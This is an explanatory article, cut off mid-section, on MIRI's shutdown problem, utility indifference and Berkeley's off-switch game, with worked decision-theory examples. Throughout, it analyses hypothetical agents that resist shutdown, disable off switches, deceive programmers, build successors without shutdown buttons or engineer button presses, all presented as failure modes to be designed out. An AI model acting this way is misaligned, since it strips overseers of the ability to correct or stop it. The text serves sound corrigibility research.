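# MIRI's shutdown problem and Berkeley's off-switch game

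## Why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off

The shutdown problem and the off-switch game are mathematical models of the same situation. A machine is pursuing a goal that its makers may have got wrong, and they want to be able to turn it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, published the shutdown problem with a colleague from Oxford in 2014 and 2015. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with the off-switch game in 2016 and 2017. Both belong to the study of corrigibility. An AI is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

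The off switch is an old idea for keeping machines under control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". This works with an ordinary program. Programmers who find a bug stop the program, change it and start it again, and the program does nothing to prevent them. The two papers concern a machine capable enough to notice the switch and interfere with it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can explain why it might do so.

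### Utility and expected utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. A *utility function* assigns every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, "prefers" means only that the agent would choose one outcome over another if it could, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the subject with someone who is planning a long walk and has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent and ranks the four possible outcomes like this:

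| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has one of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella, even though it would do better without it on most such days. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, so doubling them all or adding 100 to each would not change the choice.

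The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the year before, argued that an advanced machine would choose in this way because inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by his own standards. Other agents can also exploit him by offering a series of bets that he accepts willingly and is bound to lose on. A theorem from the foundations of economics shows that an agent avoids all such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competition and natural selection remove the inconsistencies that rivals are already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite its own code would look for the rest and remove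 those too.

That is a prediction about where self-improvement leads, and a system might stop well short of it. The theorem also doesn't specify which utility function the agent ends up with. Both papers assume an agent that already maximises expected utility, and analyse what it does about its switch.

### Shutdown as an obstacle to other goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) concluded that almost any capable goal-directed system would try to protect itself, even though the definition of expected utility doesn't mention survival. Its example was a chess-playing robot, chosen because it seems harmless. A later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), explains why the robot would resist being unplugged, a safeguard roboticists often cite to reassure people. Once unplugged, the robot wins no more games. Its utility function counts games won, so a future in which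 it is unplugged scores very low, and actions that make that future less likely score higher.

Staying switched on is then an *instrumental* goal, one that an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. Stuart Russell, one of the four Berkeley authors, made the same point with a different errand in a June 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it. The line that people usually quote, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," appears in Russell's slides from a workshop the following January (Russell, 2017).

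Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. The robot estimates a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and is otherwise certain to deliver. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9. If it first disables the switch, at a 1 per cent risk of damaging a part it needs, its expected utility is 0.99. The robot therefore disables the switch, but only because doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive, and it would gain nothing by disabling the switch after the delivery.

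Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that some had disagreed, arguing that an AI would have no reason to resist unless someone explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members who stood up and shouted at him, and critics who called the argument anthropomorphic or thought it held only for creatures that had evolved. Omohundro has the better argument here, because the coffee calculation uses a goal, a probability and a comparison of two numbers, and involves neither evolution nor emotion.

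The argument holds only under certain conditions, however. It fails for what Omohundro calls "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, which he sets aside. An Alignment Forum entry on Russell's remark adds that the agent must understand the connection between its own inactivity and the missing coffee. Disabling the switch must also improve the robot's chance of success. If doing so had carried a 15 per cent risk of ruining the errand, the robot would have scored 0.85 by tampering and 0.9 by leaving the switch alone.

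So the argument establishes a reason to avoid shutdown, which other considerations can outweigh. Omohundro calls such reasons "drives", meaning tendencies that a system follows unless something contradicts them. He sometimes claims more. In the 2013 post, a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, and it becomes a killer because its utility function attaches no penalty to murder. That step needs further premises about what the robot can do and what else it could try, while the reason to avoid being unplugged needs very few.

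The same logic applies to attempts to change the machine's goal. A robot that values only chess will rate a future in which it has been made to value checkers as well as worse, because less chess gets played there. *Corrigibility*, the MIRI paper (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), extends the argument to a case where the programmers give an agent the wrong utility function by mistake and the agent is clever enough to work this out. The agent still has no reason to let them fix the error, because it judges the repair by the utility function it has, and by that measure the repair makes things worse. Telling the agent what its programmers intended therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, and the agent may even have a reason to hide the mismatch.

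Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to write a simple program that stops when someone presses a button. The difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a new agent that has no button.

### Belief and the value of free information

The coffee robot was sure of its goal and unsure only about what people would do. In the Berkeley model, the robot is also unsure about its goal, so the model has to describe how an ideal reasoner handles uncertainty.

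In decision theory, a belief is a probability distribution, which gives each possibility a number so that the numbers add up to one. The walker's belief about the weather is 30 per cent rain, 70 per cent dry. This is her *prior*, her belief before she sees further evidence. Suppose dark clouds appear before 80 per cent of rainy walks and 20 per cent of dry ones. The probability of dark clouds followed by rain is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of dark clouds followed by dry weather is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If she sees dark clouds, she keeps only those two cases and divides each by their total, 0.38, which raises the probability of rain to about 63 per cent. If she sees a clear sky, the same procedure lowers it to about 10 per cent. Revising a belief this way is called *updating*, and the rule for doing it is Bayes' rule.

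Does looking help? Multiply the utilities from the first table by the probabilities of the four combinations of sky and weather, and each action's expected utility splits into a part earned under dark clouds and a part earned under a clear sky:

| | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds | 2.56 | 1.40 |
| Clear sky | 4.84 | 5.60 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.00 |

A walker who packs without looking at the sky has to choose one column, and the better one totals 7.40. If she looks first, she can choose the better entry in each row, taking the umbrella under dark clouds and leaving it under a clear sky, for a total of 2.56 + 5.60 = 8.16. Looking therefore adds 0.76, even though the sky is unreliable evidence. An infallible forecast would raise the total to 8.8.

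The pattern holds for any number of actions and any number of possible observations. Write g(k, j) for the entry in row k and column j. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The left side is what the agent expects to get if it observes first and then chooses the best action. The right side is what it expects to get if it commits to an action beforehand. Choosing a column separately for each row can never do worse than choosing one column for all the rows, because the agent could always pick the same column every time. The two sides are equal when a single action is best whatever the agent observes. For example, a walker who is initially 90 per cent sure of rain takes the umbrella whichever sky she sees, so looking neither helps nor harms her.

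The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. Economists and philosophers know the result as the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier work on it. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he left unpublished, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson came close to it in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

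The words "free" and "expected" both matter there. A particular piece of evidence can mislead. On 6 walks in 100, the walker sees a clear sky, leaves the umbrella and gets wet. The theorem shows only that looking is at least as good on average, by the agent's own probabilities. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's other assumptions. The observation must not change the thing observed. His counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly on what it sees and then choose the best action. More evidence is no use to a compulsive loser who reads it perfectly but picks the worst option. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz even calls the conclusion false when it is stated without qualification, though it holds for an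 ideal reasoner who can make a free and harmless observation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their central result on this theorem. They call a robot's reason for letting people control its off switch "exactly analogous" to it, since the robot can learn from a person's decision whether its plan was good.

### The two papers

MIRI released its report in October 2014. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, describes corrigibility as a new problem area and names four authors: Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They presented the paper in January 2015 at an AI conference workshop in Austin, Texas. Its central example, the *shutdown problem*, is to design a utility function under which an agent shuts down when a button is pressed, but neither prevents anyone from pressing the button nor causes it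 to be pressed. The researchers wanted a case small enough to analyze exactly, and did not plan to put such buttons on real machines. They reported that none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell released the Berkeley paper as a preprint in November 2016 and published it in 2017. They describe their model, the *off-switch game*, as "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem, for which they cite the MIRI paper. They say the earlier work tried to add something to a given utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. By their account, its best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

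"The Off-Switch Game" then offers an "alternative formulation of this problem". In it, a robot does not know the utility function of the human it works for, and treats what the human does with the switch as evidence about that function. Soares and colleagues had briefly considered making an agent uncertain about its utility function, but doubted that this would be enough.

The phrase "alternative formulation" leaves open whether the off-switch game solves the shutdown problem or replaces it with a different one. MIRI's "Corrigibility" starts with a goal that programmers have already written down, perhaps badly, and looks for a way to make the machine accept shutdown anyway. Berkeley's "The Off-Switch Game" starts with a machine that has been uncertain about the goal from the beginning.

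## The 2015 paper: a shutdown button added to an untrusted goal

Most of Soares and colleagues' paper is about what goes wrong when programmers add a shutdown button to an agent whose goal they do not trust.

### What counts as corrigible

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these four:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
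2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds subsystems or modifies itself. Any agents it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues think it is wrong to keep the goal and add penalties for deception, blocking the button, or building an agent without a button. They compare this to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. An agent that knows it has the wrong goal still has a reason to hide this from its programmers. A penalty for deception leaves that reason in place, so the agent searches for ways to influence their beliefs that their definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They argue that nobody should build a machine that runs this search,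 even if the search never succeeds.

They therefore set the demanding standard that the agent should have no incentive to resist shutdown, so their formal requirements concern what a utility function gives an agent reason to do. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) preferred a definition based on what the agent does, partly because outsiders can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals.

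### A model with three steps

Shutting a machine down is the crudest form of correction, so it is a convenient place to start. In the model, the agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation, o. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down.

The agent has a probability for every observation given every first action, written p(o ; a₁), so it can foresee that hiding the button would make a press less likely. Its utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent finds the best second action for each first action and observation, then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices. Any incentive to meddle with the button will affect its choice of first action.

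The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The *normal* utility function, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and Soares and colleagues describe it as potentially flawed and therefore "untrusted". The *shutdown* utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
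2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

These are narrower than the definition of corrigibility. They don't require the agent to repair a broken button, and they cover deception only where it affects whether someone presses the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third item, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

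### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

The simplest combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. U_S assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down and a lower utility to anything else. Alone, U_S would produce the same behaviour whatever the size of c, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But once U_N and U_S are combined, the agent compares c with the utility it could get by carrying on.

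Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can prevent the press at a cost of 1, or it can make sure that the press happens. Its three options have these expected utilities:

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + c/2
- prevent the press: 10 − 1 = 9
- cause the press: c

| Reward c | Leave alone | Prevent | Cause | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
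| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 | Prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Leave alone |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 | Cause |

Preventing the press beats leaving the button alone when 9 > 5 + c/2, that is, when c is below 8. Causing the press beats leaving it alone when c > 5 + c/2, that is, when c is above 10.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the lower threshold. Take any action a⁻ that costs something by U_N's measure and makes a press less likely than the default action a* does. Then there is a number ζ such that the agent prefers a⁻ whenever c is below it:

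ζ = v_N(a⁻) − (1/δ) × p(no press ; a*) × χ

Here v_N(a⁻) is the value of normal operation after the interference, χ is the cost of interfering, and δ is the increase it causes in the probability of avoiding a press. In the example, ζ = 9 − (1/0.5) × 0.5 × 1 = 8. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which a costly action makes a press more likely. The agent prefers any such action once c is high enough.

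The same reasoning applies beyond buttons. The blog post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of a gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10, who expects $55 on average. If the casino cuts the larger prize to $90 but raises the chance of winning it to three in four, the gambler expects $70 and should accept. An agent that interferes with its button likewise gives up some of the value of the better outcome to make that outcome more likely.

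Setting c too high may be the more dangerous mistake. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that would gain from shutdown but cannot reach its shutdown button. It might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press the button. Goldstein (2024) replies in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this problem is not so serious. The paper defends giving an AI shutdown as its goal, partly because such an AI will push its off-button if it has access to it. This argument applies only while the agent can reach the button.

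Later work has extended the two theorems beyond this small model. Thorstad describes a 2024 result by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a press, cause one or leave the button alone. Given six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects and places no value on leaving the button alone for its own sake. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject that assumption. He also argues that such theorems need substantial further assumptions before they support conclusions about catastrophe from AI.

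In the worked example, the agent leaves the button alone when c, the reward for shutting down, is between 8 and 10. This safe range exists only because preventing the press lowers the agent's utility. If prevention lowers it by χ, the lower threshold is 10 − 2χ, so when χ is 0.1 the threshold rises to 9.8. For an agent clever enough to interfere with almost no loss of utility, the only safe value is 10, which is what normal operation is worth. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c this way, then explain that it has to change along with the agent's prospects. An agent that wins the lottery may now find normal operation worth 1,000, and it will give up a lot of utility to avoid a shutdown worth 10. If its prospects fall to 2, it will press the button itself.

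### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues examine a remedy called *utility indifference*, which corrects the utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, had proposed the idea in 2010. In a companion paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong recalls that people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever push its off button. He objected that "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. He proposed leaving the AI's beliefs accurate and adjusting its values instead.

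In the three-step model, the adjustment is a term f that the programmers add to the shutdown branch:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N
- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁)

The agent should expect the same from both branches, whatever its first action. Writing E[ · ] for an expected value and the vertical bar for "given that", this means

E[U_N | no press ; a₁] = E[U_S | press ; a₁] + f(a₁),

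and therefore

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁].

The first part of f is a bonus that makes up for everything the agent expects to lose by shutting down, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press. Both expectations are defined only if every first action leaves some chance that the button is pressed and some chance that it isn't.

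The definition of f avoids circularity, even though f depends on what the agent will do in the last step, and that choice depends on U, which contains f. The value of f varies only with the first action, so it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding a constant to every option does not change which one is best, so an agent that sees a press chooses exactly as if it were maximising U_S, and shuts down. This result is Theorem 3, and it satisfies the first desideratum.

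Now return to the example with c = 4, where the uncorrected agent prevented the press. To keep both branches possible, let an attempt to prevent the press succeed 99 per cent of the time, and let an attempt to cause one, also at a cost of 1, succeed just as often:

| First action | U_N if no press | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
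| Try to prevent the press | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Try to cause the press | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Each row has the same total in both branches, so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. An action's expected utility is what normal operation would be worth after it. The agent leaves the button alone, whatever the value of c. If it wins the lottery, f rises to match. In general (Theorem 4), the agent always chooses its first action to maximize expected U_N given no press, so it will not give up any of that utility to change the probability of a press.

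Until the agent observes the button, it therefore behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N that believes nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). If nobody does, it continues to behave that way. This appears to satisfy the fifth desideratum.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later called this behaviour "effective disbelief" and explained it with a bet. If an agent receives the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has staked, it will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet affects its reward only when the coin lands tails. It acts as if heads were impossible. The indifferent agent likewise acts as if the shutdown button could not be pressed, which leads to both of the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

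### Successor agents without a shutdown button

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and must write software to control the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely halts the machines when somebody presses the button, but the extra work would lower U_N by 0.01. Without that work, the machines would keep running after a press, an outcome with a U_S value of −1,000.

| | Machines that stop | Machines that do not stop |
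|---|---|---|
| U_N if no press | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S if pressed | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total if pressed | 9.99 | 10 |

The correction subtracts U_S, which cancels the penalty in full. The agent then compares 9.99 with 10 and builds machines that do not stop. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the gain and however severe the penalty. The agent will give up no utility to keep its successor agents obedient or, by the same reasoning, to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, gives the general warning to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

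*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a case in which the agent itself does shut down. An AI is coordinating drones around the world, and its designers want it to land them before it switches off. They can give a careful shutdown a much higher score than one in which the drones fall out of the sky, but the correction brings both to the same total. If arranging a careful shutdown would lower the agent's score at all beforehand, the agent won't do it.

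Armstrong also accepted that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and said the method would need other measures to supplement it. He wrote that an agent indifferent to a change in its values would sacrifice anything it might value after the change for a tiny gain now. He called this a feature of the setup, though possibly an undesirable one.

The failure is hard to patch because it follows from something the programmers asked for. The fifth desideratum requires the agent to behave like someone who cares only about U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. Such a person would skip the extra 0.01 of work, but the fourth desideratum requires the agent to spend effort on a shutdown that may never come.

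### Managing the news

In the other failure, the agent presses its own button, even though the correction was meant to prevent this. Suppose the observation now includes the result of a coin toss as well as the state of the button. U_N gives the agent 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch or build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

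By Theorem 4, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected U_N *given no press*. If it just watches, the lack of a press is no evidence about the coin, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. The correction then gives it 10 after a press as well, so its own score is 10 even when the coin lands tails. This violates the third desideratum.

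The second desideratum fails in the same way. If an arm already pressed the button on *heads*, no press would mean tails, worth 0. Removing the arm would raise the value back to 5, so the agent would remove it.

Coins and arms are harmless, but the programmers can take the arm's place. If they tend to shut the agent down whenever it gets what it regards as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people press the button in exactly those cases. It could do this however improbable its preferred outcome was. Arbital illustrates this with a related proposal that gives the no-press branch a fixed weight of 75 per cent. An AI built that way could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and behave as though it had a 75 per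 cent chance of winning. In Soares and colleagues' version, the AI would behave as though it were certain to win.

Soares and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who criticised one school of decision theory for "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent chooses its action based on what it would learn if the button were not pressed, when it should choose based on what the action would cause. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, and left it to future work.

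Jessica Taylor proposed such a remedy in 2016, called *causal indifference*. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent imagines someone intervening to set the button's state, regardless of what came before. It scores each plan by adding U_N with the button set to unpressed and U_S with the button set to pressed. The agent then gains nothing from the mechanical arm, because holding the button in place does not change the coin, and it gets 5 from U_N with or without the arm. The runaway machinery also lowers the agent's score, because no correction term cancels the −1,000. This fixes both failures in these examples. But by Carey and Everitt's account, a causally indifferent agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button. Arbital also reports a suspicion that such an agent might misjudge the real world, where the button's state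 and the events around it are linked.

### The verdict, and attempts since

Soares and colleagues concluded that "a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem does not yet exist". They suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether. They were also unsure how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour while it "otherwise" maximises U_N. An agent that puts no limit on this effort may use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down.

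Even the shutdown utility function, which "Corrigibility" assumes from the start, is hard to write. A program on one computer can shut down by saving itself to disk and cutting the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its machinery, but dismantling everything it had built could keep parts of the agent running for days.

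Several researchers have since claimed to meet the five desiderata under stated conditions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to avoid building unstoppable subagents, and adds a sixth desideratum, that the shutdown should succeed. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five in a certain class of environments where the agent can replace its rewards with a very large constant. Nayebi instead uses five reward functions, ranked so that higher ones always take priority. The first rewards the agent for waiting for the human's decision, and the last rewards it for pursuing the task.

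Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, stays closer to indifference. The designers let the agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking one. They then reward each action with what it would have been worth if the agent *had* refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. In Hudson's example, a robot crossing a grid may receive a shutdown request and could detour to a button that disables such requests. Because the robot can refuse without penalty, the detour only wastes time. With the bonus, its best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any request. Hudson claims that the method meets four of the desiderata, and that an extended version meets the one on successor agents. The incentive is weaker where the agent can block requests without losing anything, so Hudson says that designers must make sure that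 tampering involves at least some loss.

Each claim depends on its own model and conditions, and the field has not agreed that any of them settles the matter. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no existing algorithm satisfied all the criteria. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 preprint, still cites Soares and colleagues for the view that building an agent stably indifferent to correction is an unsolved design problem.

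### The objection to uncertainty about the goal

A commenter on Arbital's article also objects that researchers had described corrigibility as a kind of intellectual humility, whereas indifference treats the symptoms of lacking it. Soares and colleagues also wrote that the system would ideally somehow understand that it might be flawed, but that nobody was close to formalising this.

Near the start of their paper, Soares and colleagues reject an apparent step in that direction, which is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, as in the off-switch game. They grant that such an agent may appear to change its preferences as it learns, but it works out the correct behaviour from its observations using a rule the programmers wrote. If that rule is wrong, the agent will resist having it corrected, just as an ordinary agent resists having its goal corrected.

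Their example, which they call overly simplistic, is an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, without being told what satisfies them. The programmers expect to steer it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. When the programmers try to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it resists. It treats their protest as evidence that they are dissatisfied now, which it can change by drugging them. Nothing they say can count as evidence that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise, because the agent was never uncertain about that.

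This is an example rather than a theorem, so it shows that uncertainty can fail but not that it must. Armstrong's companion paper examines more closely when it does. His agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to value is baking cakes or causing deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right. Good's theorem on free information suggests that it should ask, and it does if it scores each outcome by the values that turn out to be correct. Asking then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, the agent causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

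Two small design mistakes reverse this. In the first, the agent uses its present, evenly divided values to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. Asking then scores only 1, so the agent doesn't ask. In the second, the agent can already predict that the programmers will say "cake", but its values change only when it hears the answer. Asking also scores 1 here, against 1.5 for not asking, so the agent deliberately avoids hearing the answer.

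Armstrong's remedy is to require that the agent's actions not change, on average, the probability it assigns to a given set of values being correct, even after it takes any other fact into account. An agent that can foresee the answer to a question must already believe that answer. It then gains nothing by avoiding questions or trying to get particular answers. Armstrong did not know how to design such an agent in general, and turned to indifference, a rougher method that he could at least write down.

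## The 2017 game: a robot unsure what the human wants

Armstrong's agent, unsure whether to value cakes or deaths, had a reason to ask its programmers only if it scored each outcome by the values that turned out to be correct. The robot in the Berkeley model scores outcomes this way from the start. It tries to maximize a human's utility function while unsure what that function is, and "The Off-Switch Game" analyzes how such a robot treats its off switch.

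### Assistance games

The off-switch game belongs to a family of models now called *assistance games*, in which a robot maximises a human's utility function without knowing what that function is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by the same four Berkeley researchers, defined the basic version, which is still often called CIRL after the paper. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human observes, though both know how likely each value of θ was at the start. The robot has to infer θ from what the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the robot's belief also matters to the human, who may choose an action partly for what it will teach the robot.

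On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a person's morning routine. A robot that adopted the person's goals as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot in an assistance game would learn the routine and have the coffee ready while the person was washing.

Researchers have mostly studied small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier ones with about ten possible goals or fewer, set on small grids where the player collects objects such as lemons or gemstones. The off-switch game is even smaller because the robot has only one action to decide on. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that designing a present-day system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own.

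### Three moves and their payoffs

The human, H, has a utility function but cannot write it down correctly. The robot, R, is considering one action, a, which would be worth U to H. U may be negative. H knows U when deciding whether to press the off switch, while R has only a prior over it. R moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** R carries out a without giving H a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch first.
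- **Switch itself off.** Nothing happens, and H gets 0.
- **Defer.** R tells H that it would like to do a, and waits. H then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| R's move | H presses the switch | H does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Giving shutdown a value of 0 is only a choice of scale, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing. The top row has the same entry twice because pressing the switch has no effect once R has bypassed it.

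R and H share the same payoffs, because R is trying to maximise H's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent models that economists use to study, for instance, how a company should pay an employee. The employee has their own interests, so the company needs to set wages that align those interests with its own. R has no interests of its own, and the difficulty is that nobody can write a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation.

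The game is heavily simplified. R incurs no penalty for disabling the switch or for waiting, H understands the proposal, and R does exactly what it proposed. The researchers mention adding a penalty for disabling the switch, more options for R, or a second human, but leave these to future work. They compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another simple model of many more complicated situations.

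### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that H allows the action when it is worth U. If R defers, H gets U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise. The expected value of deferring, averaged over R's beliefs about U, is therefore E[π(U)U].

If R doesn't defer, it can act, which is worth E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It would choose the better of these. The *incentive to defer*, Δ, is the difference:

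Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each of them and keeping the smaller answer, so

Δ = min( E[π(U)U] − E[U], E[π(U)U] ).

The expression before the comma is the advantage of deferring over acting. It equals E[−(1 − π(U))U], which depends only on the cases where H presses the switch, rising when H stops something harmful and falling when H stops something good. The expression after the comma is the advantage of deferring over switching off, and depends only on the cases where H lets R go ahead.

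R strictly prefers to defer only if deferring has a positive advantage over both acting and switching off. In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides about the model, Hadfield-Menell describes the advantage over acting as an incentive for corrigibility and the advantage over switching off as an incentive for functionality. It's easy to provide one without the other. For example, a robot that always turns itself off never resists anyone, but it is useless.

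### A human who never errs

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper assumes that H always makes the right choice, allowing the action when U is at least 0 and pressing the switch when U is negative. So π(U) is 1 if U is at least 0, and otherwise 0. π(U)U therefore equals max(U, 0), which is U with its negative values replaced by zeros.

Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so the same is true of the averages. Deferring is therefore worth at least as much as either acting or switching off. This means Δ cannot be negative, which is the first part of the theorem.

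For the second part, put the faultless human's policy into the formula:

Δ = min( Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] ).

Here the advantage of deferring over acting is the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the average size of the harm. Its advantage over switching off is the chance that the action is beneficial, multiplied by the average benefit. If R gives some probability to harm and some to benefit, both products are positive, so Δ is positive and deferring is the only best move. Deferring ties with acting if R has ruled out harm, and with switching off if R has ruled out benefit.

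Δ is positive however small the robot's doubt is. A robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of its plan still strictly prefers to let H check it, because an H who never errs will stop the robot only when stopping helps.

### Booking a hotel

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* illustrates the game with a personal assistant that has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the numbers and calls the user Alice. The assistant doesn't know how much Alice would like the hotel, and it considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely.

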